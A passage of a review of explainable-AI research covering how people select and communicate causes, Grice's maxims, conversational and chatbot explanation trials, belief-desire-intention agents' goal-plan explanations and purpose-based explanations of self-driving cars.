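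Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences in two experiments. In the first, people knew whether the outcome required both causes or only one, and inferred from the explanation whether the cited cause was normal. In the second, they knew which cause was normal and inferred whether the outcome required both. People made these inferences both for unusual events and for acts that broke a rule.

A program that selects causes differently from people could therefore mislead them with a true statement. Suppose a bank's program gives income as the reason for every refusal because income has the largest weight in its model. An applicant with an ordinary income may conclude that hers is unusually low. Kirfel and colleagues studied how people interpret other people, so users might not draw the same inferences from a program, but the program's answer would include no warning against them.

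### Size, relevance, abnormality and changeability

Feature attribution methods usually select features by the size of their contribution. LIME, for example, keeps the features with the largest weights. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes a similar method that treats features above a threshold as the main drivers of the prediction. If the explanation is good, the model's confidence should remain high when the less relevant features are removed.

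Choosing the causes with the largest SHAP values can partly match people's preference for abnormal causes. If Alice needs both colours, SHAP gives 0.63 to the green ball and 0.33 to the blue, because it measures each ball's contribution relative to the average game, in which green is rare. If either colour is enough, SHAP gives each ball 0.27, whereas people would be expected to favour blue.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a method closer to Quillien and Lucas's model. To explain an agent's action, the program goes back to a moment before the action, simulates many ways events could have continued, and selects causes by the size of their effect across the simulations.

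Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, propose starting from the recipient instead. Drawing on research into how people select causes, they suggest that a program could prioritise features the recipient finds relevant, abnormal or changeable. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's age, her income, her recent credit inquiries and the fact that she applied on a Sunday, in descending order of their effect on the decision. An explanation based on effect size would start with her age. A loan officer would probably consider her income most relevant, and an engineer looking for faults would want to know that the day of the week affected the decision. The applicant could most easily change how often she applies for credit.

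These goals can conflict. The engineer most needs to see the Sunday feature, but an explanation tailored to what the loan officer finds relevant would play it down.

### Selecting features with people's input

Lai and colleagues built a system for the relevance goal and tested it on film reviews. A language model judges whether a review is positive or negative, and LIME highlights the ten words that counted most. The researchers trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. The system then adapts the explanations in three steps:

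1. **Collect opinions.** A person looks at ten reviews and either writes down the words that matter for judging them or says whether they agree with each word LIME highlighted.
2. **Predict relevance.** A small statistical model learns from these answers to predict which words in new reviews the person would consider relevant.
3. **Grey out the rest.** The explanation still shows LIME's other words, but in grey.

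In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. Compared with those who saw ordinary LIME explanations, people who had given their opinions found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the study more mentally demanding. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

Agreeing or disagreeing with highlighted words worked better than writing words down, producing about 52 relevant words per person compared with 11. The words people wrote down were mostly positive, such as "masterpiece", and the system trained on them often greyed out useful words, including "best".

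The second study, with 161 new people, spared them this work by using the majority opinion of the earlier participants who had commented on LIME's words. For a random selection of reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary explanation | Selective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
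| Highlighted words that supported the right answer when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the reviews the AI had judged wrongly, while accuracy on the others rose only from about 94% to 95%. This is encouraging, since many kinds of explanation make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. But when Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 20 reviews from the first study, selective explanations brought no significant gain, and if anything accuracy was slightly lower. They attribute this to that set of reviews, because participants in the first study had made most of their mistakes on just two of them, but the benefit has still appeared with only one of the two samples.

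The last row of the table suggests how selection may have helped. When the AI wrongly called a review negative, words such as "this" and "to" had often counted towards its answer. With those words greyed out, a larger share of the remaining words pointed to the right answer, so participants may have become better at judging the review without understanding the AI any better. Participants said they understood it better, but Lai and colleagues did not test whether they could predict its judgements.

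The method also depends on people knowing the subject. Almost anyone can tell which words make a review positive, but patients can't say which parts of an X-ray are relevant to a diagnosis. Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts in such cases.

### Whether people want a short explanation

Miller wrote that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event. More recent tests suggest that they may still want more than the shortest explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 698 people in the United States each imagined receiving one of six AI decisions, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six kinds of explanation for it. One kind listed all the factors behind the decision. Most of the others only compared the person's case with another, giving either a minimal difference or a similarity.

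Overall, people rated the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. The exception was the refused loan, where people preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got one. For a delayed journey, a comparison with the person's usual trip did about as well as the complete explanation.

This contradicts Miller less directly than it seems to. The "complete" explanation covered a handful of factors, far fewer than the 30 causes in Hilton's diagram. People also ranked the explanations side by side, which may favour the one with the most information, and nobody tested what they had understood. The study does suggest that when a model uses only a few features, mentioning just one or two of them can leave people dissatisfied.

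In written comments, 135 participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned particular features. One participant wrote about being unemployed that "there is no other reason that matters". Such comments support selecting causes by relevance, but they also show the danger of doing so, because this participant was judging the explanation by a prior belief about loans.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested whether people prefer a semi-factual that comes with a reason. A semi-factual describes a change that would not have altered the output, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful". Participants preferred a version that also gave the customer's fair credit score as a reason to the version without it.

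Another approach is to select features before training the model. Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, choose features that are both informative and easy for people to understand, so the explanation has fewer obscure features to leave out. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes a user test in which people compare these explanations with ones based on the most informative features alone. The researchers removed a question about whether an explanation included only the most relevant variables, because participants never saw the excluded features and so couldn't answer it.

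## Explanation as conversation

After choosing one or two causes, an explainer still has to tell them to someone. Denis Hilton held that explaining, unlike causal attribution, needs a listener, and he argued in 1990 that this step follows the same rules as any other conversation. Miller noted in his review that explainable AI researchers had so far paid little attention to this step.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, imagines someone asking why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. The decision depended on the two countries being at war, but Hilton argues that "because they were at war" does not explain it, since they would also have been at war if the United States had chosen to defeat Japan by conventional means. The answer also breaks the rules of conversation, because anyone who asks the question already knows about the war.

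### Grice's maxims and a refused loan

The rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in a conversation cooperate by following four maxims. The earlier loan example can illustrate what breaking each one looks like. The applicant had an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, and she scored 2 when the bank required 3. If she asked why the bank refused her, a good answer would be that she missed a payment and would otherwise have scored 4 and got the loan.

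| Maxim | What it requires | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say what you believe to be true | "Nobody with your income gets this loan." |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | "Your score was too low." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Our model is right about 92% of applicants." |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "DELINQ_12M contributed −2.0 to the decision function." |

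Only the first of the bad answers has to be false. A developer who checked the program's answers for accuracy alone could pass the other three. (Whether a model's account of itself is true is a separate problem.)

If the applicant replies that she knows about the missed payment but that the bank's website was down that day, repeating even the good answer would break the maxim of quantity. So a program can't satisfy the maxims by producing one well-written text. Like the imagined arthropod program, it has to keep track of what the user believes and what it has already told them, and accept follow-up questions and objections.

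Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, propose using contrast to meet the maxims of quantity and relation. Their program schedules hospital nurses and adds penalty points when a schedule breaks a policy, for example 7 points if a night shift that needs three nurses has only one. If a user asks about an assignment, the program checks what would have gone wrong without that assignment. The contrast can still include things the user already knows.

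People do not seem to need unusual social skill to take a listener's knowledge into account. In one experiment in *Attribution in conversational context*, people who habitually watch how they come across to others were no more likely than the rest, and if anything less likely, to fit their explanations to what the person asking knew.

### A protocol drawn from transcripts

Some designers of expert systems had already tried to follow the user's knowledge during a conversation, as Alison Cawsey did in her EDGE system of 1993. Philosophers, notably Douglas Walton, had also described how an explanation dialogue should run. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that such models were idealised, and started from real conversations instead. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts:

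| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court hearings | 145 |
| Interviews by journalists | 118 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 85 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 |

The researchers labelled each piece of text by hand, for instance as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, then grouped the labels and worked out which tended to follow which. A typical dialogue contained several what-questions, explanations and acknowledgements. People often argued with each other's explanations, except on Reddit, but they hardly ever argued with a chatbot's.

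The resulting protocol treats an explanation as a game with permitted moves:

1. A dialogue opens with a question, an explanation or an argument.
2. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification.
3. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it.
4. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation. The other party accepts the point, counters it or explains further, and the explanation can then resume.
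5. The dialogue can end after an explanation or an acknowledgement. A question on a new topic starts another one.

Madumal and colleagues tried this with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent predicted an opponent's plans from their moves and eye movements, and the player could discuss the predictions in a chat window. In one dialogue, the agent named a route the opponent was looking at. The player asked a follow-up question, whether the opponent was heading for Pittsburgh, and the agent explained further. The player then objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed, adding that the opponent's gaze had moved there.

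Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players made a new move before finishing the last one, such as starting an argument right after asking a question. The test was lenient because the protocol allows most of what a player would naturally do, and only the players could break it. A hidden human wrote the agent's messages and had instructions to follow the protocol. Madumal and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the agent better.

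The protocol also gives no help with choosing what to say, which is the most important part of explanation in Hilton's view. It specifies only what kind of move can come next. The formal framework behind it has a place for each party's commitments, which could have been used to record what the explainee had accepted, but Madumal and colleagues left it empty because they couldn't observe commitments in the transcripts. Walton's model had a separate stage for examining whether the explanation had worked, whereas theirs only requires the explainee to say that it did.

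### Choosing the statement that helps most

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, deal with the missing part, which is how an explainer decides what to say to a particular listener. In their model, Alice first works out what Bob probably believes from the fact that he asked why, and from the earlier moments when he could have asked and didn't. She then looks for the statement that would leave him least confused, now and later:

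value of a statement = p(this event) + γ · p(next event) + γ² · p(the one after) + …

Each p is the probability that Bob would give the event after hearing the statement, averaged over what he might believe beforehand. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much his future confusion matters. Every statement has a cost, which rises with its length and with the number of things in it that Bob already knows. Chandra and colleagues call the second part a social cost, because telling people what they know can seem condescending. Alice usually picks the best statement, but not always:

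chance of choosing a statement ∝ exp(β · (value − cost))

The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best one.

Suppose Alice is taking Bob to a shop. Main Street is closed, so they walk around it, and Bob says nothing. Then they turn towards a cash machine because Alice needs cash, and Bob asks why they turned. Using invented numbers, suppose Bob asks about 80% of the steps that surprise him and 10% of those that don't, and that the four possibilities below were equally likely at the start.

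| What Bob already knows | Chance of silence at the detour | Chance of a question at the turn | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Only that the street is closed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Only that Alice needs cash | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Both facts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |

Bob's silence at the detour suggests he knows about the street. They will have to avoid it again on the way back. Since γ is 0.5, the value of a statement is the probability that Bob understands the turn after hearing it, plus half the probability that he will understand the second detour. Each fact Alice mentions carries a penalty of 0.1, plus 0.2 if Bob already knows it, and β is 5.

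| Statement | Value | Cost | Value − cost | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 1% |
| "I need cash" | 1.41 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 69% |
| "Main Street is closed" | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1% |
| Both | 1.50 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 29% |

If Alice had ignored Bob's silence and assumed he knew neither fact, mentioning both would have come out best, at 1.3 against 0.9.

Chandra and colleagues tested the full model on 15 scenarios of this kind, with four possible unusual circumstances. They asked 100 people to choose which statements Alice should make, and excluded five who failed most of the comprehension checks. They then fitted the model to the answers, along with versions that had one part changed or removed.

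| Version | Fit to people's choices (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but Alice considers how Bob will interpret her words | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost matters most, because people almost never included a redundant statement. Working out Bob's beliefs from his behaviour matters least. An explainer who assumed the same ordinary listener every time would have matched people's choices nearly as well, which should make such a program easier to build. But the scenarios gave Alice little evidence of Bob's beliefs, since he had taken only a few steps and asked one question. A user who has been talking to a program for an hour has revealed much more.

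The participants were also choosing explanations for a fictional listener, and nobody received one, so the fit shows only what people think a helpful explanation is. Four circumstances give only 16 possible sets of beliefs, whereas nobody could list everything a loan applicant might believe about a bank. Chandra and colleagues have applied the idea to a narrower subject, the programming language JavaScript. Adding two empty lists in JavaScript produces an empty piece of text, which is surprising. Their tool looks for a common misconception that would make a programmer expect a different result, and corrects it.

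Related work focuses more on what the listener can do. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions and found that people prefer to give explanations that point the listener to the best action. *A communication-first account of explanation* goes further and argues that widely recognised virtues of explanations follow from a theory of how people communicate.

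### Chat compared with other ways of explaining

Before language models, most programs that could discuss their explanations filled in templates and could answer only a fixed set of questions. Now a developer can connect a language model to tools such as SHAP and let users ask anything. This makes fluent dialogue easy to produce, but fluency satisfies only Grice's maxim of manner. Recent trials have started to measure whether users understand more as a result.

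Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Conversational Explanations*. They showed 60 people from outside AI explanations of the same predictions from three image classifiers, and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Participants then discussed an explanation with one of two chatbots or spent 15 minutes rereading it, and answered the question again. One chatbot was an ordinary model, LLaVA-1.5. The other was the same model after further training on conversations about explanations, which it had generated itself. A filter had removed many false statements from these conversations.

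| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanation | 45% | 47% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| Specially trained chatbot | 46% | 67% |

The groups differed significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.007), even though splitting the sample across four explanation methods left only five people in each cell. But the chatbots could supply information that the rereading group didn't have, such as how a method produces its heatmap, so a good written guide might have helped as much. Three annotators checked a sample of the better chatbot's answers and judged about one in six factually wrong. Even so, its users trusted the explanations more afterward than the other groups did.

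*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared chat with a stronger alternative, a dashboard. The study's 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult the same five kinds of explanation, through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a scripted chat that kept returning to the features the user had considered important, or an unscripted chat with GPT-4. The GPT-4 group was added after the study was preregistered.

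| Group | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. According to the paper's abstract, chat led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the tests did not support this. On the one objective measure, which compared the three features users thought most important with SHAP's ranking, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group with explanations. It was also significantly worse than the dashboard group at keeping a correct answer. The chat about users' own reasons came closest to Hilton's idea, since it responded to something the user believed,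 but it did no better than the ordinary script.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, report another null result. Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Charts showed how each feature affected the model's predictions. Half the participants could question a language model about the charts, and the other half had written answers to common questions. Later, without any help, the chat group answered 50% of questions about the prediction model correctly and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group, but neither difference was significant.

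Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, but with about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed anything short of a large effect. Participants also made only modest use of the help. The written answers were hard to improve on because the researchers had based them partly on questions people asked in a pretest. If most users have the same few questions, a short list of good answers can replace much of a conversation.

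The language models in these trials are much less capable than the best ones now available. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but it might also be more persuasive, which would not have helped the people who gave up correct answers.

### Explanations that both parties build

None of these three trials isolated the effect of the chatbot keeping track of what the user understood. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues consider such tracking essential. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) summarises the 2021 paper by Rohlfing and colleagues as arguing that explanations in general can succeed only if the explainer and the explainee construct them together. Chandra's Alice infers the gap in Bob's knowledge and fills it with one statement, but Rohlfing and colleagues think the gap is often unclear to both parties at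 first, and that they discover it by talking. The explainer therefore has to keep monitoring the explainee's understanding, for example with questions, and keep adjusting the amount and level of help to match. They call this adjustment scaffolding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) adds that a machine in such a dialogue also needs some understanding of the person.

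Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether a language model would use monitoring and scaffolding if told to. The 277 people left after exclusions spent up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1. For some participants, the researchers told the model only to explain the topic. For the rest, they also defined both terms and told the model to use both techniques.

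| | Plain instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of the model as a joint explainer (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers about the topic | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying it | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The instructions changed the conversation, and participants noticed, but they did not learn significantly more. Fichtel and colleagues point out that scores varied more in the second group, and suggest that the approach helped some people. By the same reasoning, it harmed others, since more people also did badly.

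The model seems to have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. In the 14 dialogues where a participant signalled confusion, the model's next explanations became simpler on average for sleep and black holes but 38% more complex for Quarto, with large differences between conversations. It tended to lecture in both groups. This is a weakness of one model following one set of instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well joint explanation works with a skilled explainer.

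Participants in the second group who did more of the explaining scored slightly higher on the topic (τ = 0.16). That fits the finding that students learn by explaining problems to themselves, though people who already understood the topic may have had more to say.

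## Explaining an agent's behaviour by its beliefs, desires and purposes

In everyday life, people explain behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and traits, a practice researchers call folk psychology. For example, they would normally say that Maria cycled to work because she wanted some exercise, rather than describe her brain and muscles. Viewers in Heider and Simmel's experiment even explained the movements of triangles in this way.

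### Malle's model

In Bertram Malle's account, people explaining a behaviour first judge whether it was intentional. Malle and Knobe found that people call an action intentional only if the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the necessary skill and knew what they were doing (summarised in Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*). People hesitate to say that a beginner hit a bullseye intentionally, because he wanted to hit it and tried to but lacked the skill.

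The judgement determines which kinds of explanation people look for. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, set out the kinds that Malle distinguished, and Maria can illustrate each of them:

| Behaviour | Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional: Maria cycled to work | Reason (desire) | She wanted some exercise |
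| | Reason (belief) | She thought the trains weren't running |
| | Reason (valuing) | She enjoys cycling |
| | Causal history of reasons | She grew up in Amsterdam |
| | Enabling factor | Her neighbour lent her a bicycle |
| Unintentional: Maria fell off | Cause | The road was icy |

A reason is something Maria had in mind that makes cycling a sensible choice given what she wanted and believed. Her childhood in Amsterdam may explain why she enjoys cycling, but she didn't have to think about it when she chose to cycle. The borrowed bicycle explains only how she managed to cycle. The ice made her fall without any decision on her part. "Valuing" is Malle's term for liking or disliking an action or its outcome, which he considered different from both a belief and a desire.

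People can also give a reason without a mental verb. "Because the trains weren't running" and "because she thought the trains weren't running" express the same belief, but the second suggests she may have been wrong.

In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied this model to machines. They argued, in Miller's summary, that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. They concluded that autonomous systems should explain themselves in those terms. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, write that a robot would then have to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, and give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. For example, a robot that accidentally drops a cup should mention its slippery gripper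 rather than its goals.

De Graaf and Malle combine a prediction about people with advice to designers. Even if the prediction is right, the advice could be wrong, because explanations that sound natural might give people a false idea of what the robot can do.

### Whether people explain robots as they explain humans

Thellman and colleagues tested the prediction with 90 university students, who judged eight things a character called Ellis did or felt in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was pictured as a person for 47 of the students and as a humanoid robot for the other 43. Students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation, including goals, lasting dispositions and events nobody could control. These types came from a model by the psychologists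 Böhm and Pfister, not from Malle's.

The two groups gave largely similar ratings. Students agreed with one another about the robot nearly as much as about the person. The main difference was that the groups systematically disagreed about how plausible goals and dispositions were as explanations.

The design probably made the similarity look greater than it is. Both groups read the same descriptions, several of which already used mental terms for Ellis, such as "is frustrated over cooking". A student who accepts that a robot can lie has already accepted that it acts intentionally. The students also rated explanations that the researchers supplied, so they might have explained the robot differently in their own words.

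Thellman and de Graaf cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle as further evidence that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans. These studies support the prediction for robots that look and behave somewhat like people, but they don't show that people would explain a spam filter's behaviour in the same way.

### Explanations from a goal-plan tree

Some programs already work with something like beliefs and desires. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores the information it treats as true and its goals, and uses both to choose its actions. It can list its reasons by looking them up.

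Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, developed a method for doing this, and Winikoff extended it in 2026 to questions that name a foil. Both versions use a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal down into smaller goals and finally into actions. At some points in the tree the agent has to do everything listed, and at others it chooses one option. In the running example, the agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

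- **From the kitchen**, where the coffee is free but bad. The agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- **From Ann's office**, where the coffee is free and good. Ann has to be there.
- **From the shop**, where the coffee is very good but expensive. The agent needs money.

To answer "why did you do that?", the program collects three kinds of reason:

1. **Desires.** It lists the goals above the action in the tree. It leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
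2. **Beliefs.** It lists the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options.
3. **Valuings.** For each option that was available but not chosen, it adds that the agent preferred the one it took.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. If a user asks why it got its own card, the program gives six reasons, but only two of them if the user adds "instead of a colleague's".

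| Reason in the full answer | Type | Still there when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The four missing reasons explain why the agent chose the kitchen, and they would also have applied if it had borrowed a colleague's card. The program finds where the paths to the fact and the foil separate in the tree, and drops everything above that point. It also drops anything that only explains the agent's earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those if they had been surprising.

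When the user names no foil, Winikoff's program combines the answers for every valid foil. In the coffee example, the explanation then again includes all six reasons, because the user might have expected the agent to go to the shop. The contrastive method therefore doesn't reduce the number of reasons in this case unless the user says what they expected instead.

Asking why an agent chose one action rather than a named alternative, or foil, shortens the answer more as the problem gets larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

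Winikoff and colleagues had earlier asked 109 online workers to rank, by preference, five explanations of how someone got coffee. The two most popular were a mixture of valuings and beliefs, and a concrete comparison such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". An explanation that gave the goal and the belief that made it achievable ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room") did worse. This fits Grice's maxim of quantity, since everyone already knew the person wanted coffee. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people preferred explanations with valuings, beliefs and desires, and valuings were most strongly linked to a high ranking.

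### A trial with a pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff then tested whether contrastive answers work better than full ones. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 who answered the trust questions inconsistently.

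In one scenario, a robot starts by taking ingredients from the cupboard. The full explanation is that the robot has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, wants to collect everything it needs and wants to make pancakes, and that all the ingredients are at home. The contrastive explanation is only that all the ingredients are at home.

Median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows. (The paper swaps the two figures for full explanations between one section and the next.)

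| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Contrastive explanations seem to have avoided the harm done by full ones, rather than increasing trust beyond what people had without an explanation.

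The drone comparison has another problem. In two of the three drone scenarios, the full explanation mentions a task to guide a first responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave out this mistake, which may account for some of the trust people placed in them.

At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. Winikoff suspects that the foil was sometimes wrong. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula, which explains why it didn't toss the pancake. Participants may instead have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, and only the full explanation mentioned that the first side was ready.

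The systems in these scenarios always behaved sensibly, so more trust was appropriate. The trial can't show whether contrastive answers would also help people notice when a system is wrong. If a short, confident explanation made people trust a faulty drone more, the added trust would be a concern.

### Purposes and self-driving cars

Unlike a BDI agent, a self-driving car may have no stored list of reasons, but people can still explain what it does. Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above to study which explanations people give and which they like. In one, a blue car slows down before a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right and stops for two pedestrians.

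In the first part of the study, 54 people each explained the blue car's behaviour in seven of the scenes. Half of them read that it was a self-driving car, and the other half read only that it was a car. For each scene they answered four requests:

- **Description:** describe what the car did.
- **Purpose:** explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- **Mechanism:** explain how the scenario influenced it to take these actions.
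- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

An explanation that cites a purpose is also called a teleological explanation. In the second part, 382 other people rated the answers, apart from the descriptions. Each saw one scene and 13 explanations of it, and judged among other things how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged these three ratings into a score for quality. For the scene with the pedestrians, they give these examples of well-rated answers:

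| Request | Answer in brief | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted to obey traffic law and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| Mechanism | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

Across all the scenes, answers about purpose and answers about mechanism both scored reliably higher than counterfactual ones, by about the same small amount. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of the counterfactual answers rather than a special strength of answers about purpose.

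The raters' judgements of content give better evidence for purposes. Whatever the original request, explanations got higher quality ratings when raters thought they mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality ratings better than any other feature that Gyevnar and colleagues measured, and it also best predicted whether people thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. However, the same person rated both the content and the quality of each explanation, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on everything.

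People also mentioned purposes without being asked to. Gyevnar and colleagues found words that suggest purpose in 38% of the plain descriptions, though the most common phrase was "wait to", which is weak evidence of purpose. Raters judged that 73% of the explanations combined at least two kinds. For example, "It stopped for the pedestrians to cross" gives both a cause and a purpose.

Telling the explainers that the car drove itself had no detectable effect on how much they talked about purposes or how highly their explanations were rated. But the questions given to raters always called it a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether people accept the same explanation equally well for a human driver and a machine.

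### Why counterfactuals did worse here

In the blood-alcohol studies, by contrast, people often preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that this is because a formula for blood alcohol is simple, whereas people think of a car in traffic as an agent with a goal. Goals explain an agent's behaviour well because they stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who wants to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed. We can predict this if we know the driver's goal, but not if we know only that the driver turned left at the church.

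A standard counterfactual changes the circumstances and leaves out the goal: "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped." Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can convey a purpose if it changes the action instead: "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." The study asked for changes to the scenario, so it mostly discouraged such answers.

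This account is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. In the driving study, people given the counterfactual request had to think of a different scenario, which some struggled to do, rather than directly explain the car's behaviour. Raters then judged their answers as explanations of that behaviour. People given the request about purposes had to say why the car took these actions over others, so their request already contained a contrast. In the blood-alcohol studies, researchers wrote the counterfactuals to answer the user's question, and the causal explanations used for comparison added little to what was already on the screen.

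The driving study also measured only what people thought of the explanations. In the blood-alcohol studies, ratings often didn't match accuracy, and Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether purposes would help people predict a car's behaviour. The participants all lived in the United States, and most knew how to drive. Purposes might be less helpful for a system such as network routing, whose normal behaviour is unfamiliar to most users.

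Gyevnar and colleagues think that even a refused loan might call for an explanation in terms of purpose, since an applicant could reasonably want to know how the refusal serves the bank's financial goals. That explanation would tell her why the bank uses a credit model. She would still need something else, such as a contrast with a successful applicant, to learn why the bank refused her in particular.

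### Working out a machine's goals from its behaviour

A program that explains another agent's behaviour must first infer that agent's goals. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle starts to merge. The car could have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to give way. "To avoid a collision" would explain braking hard or slowing gently, though perhaps not keeping speed, so a useful explanation also needs to include what the car expected the other driver to do.

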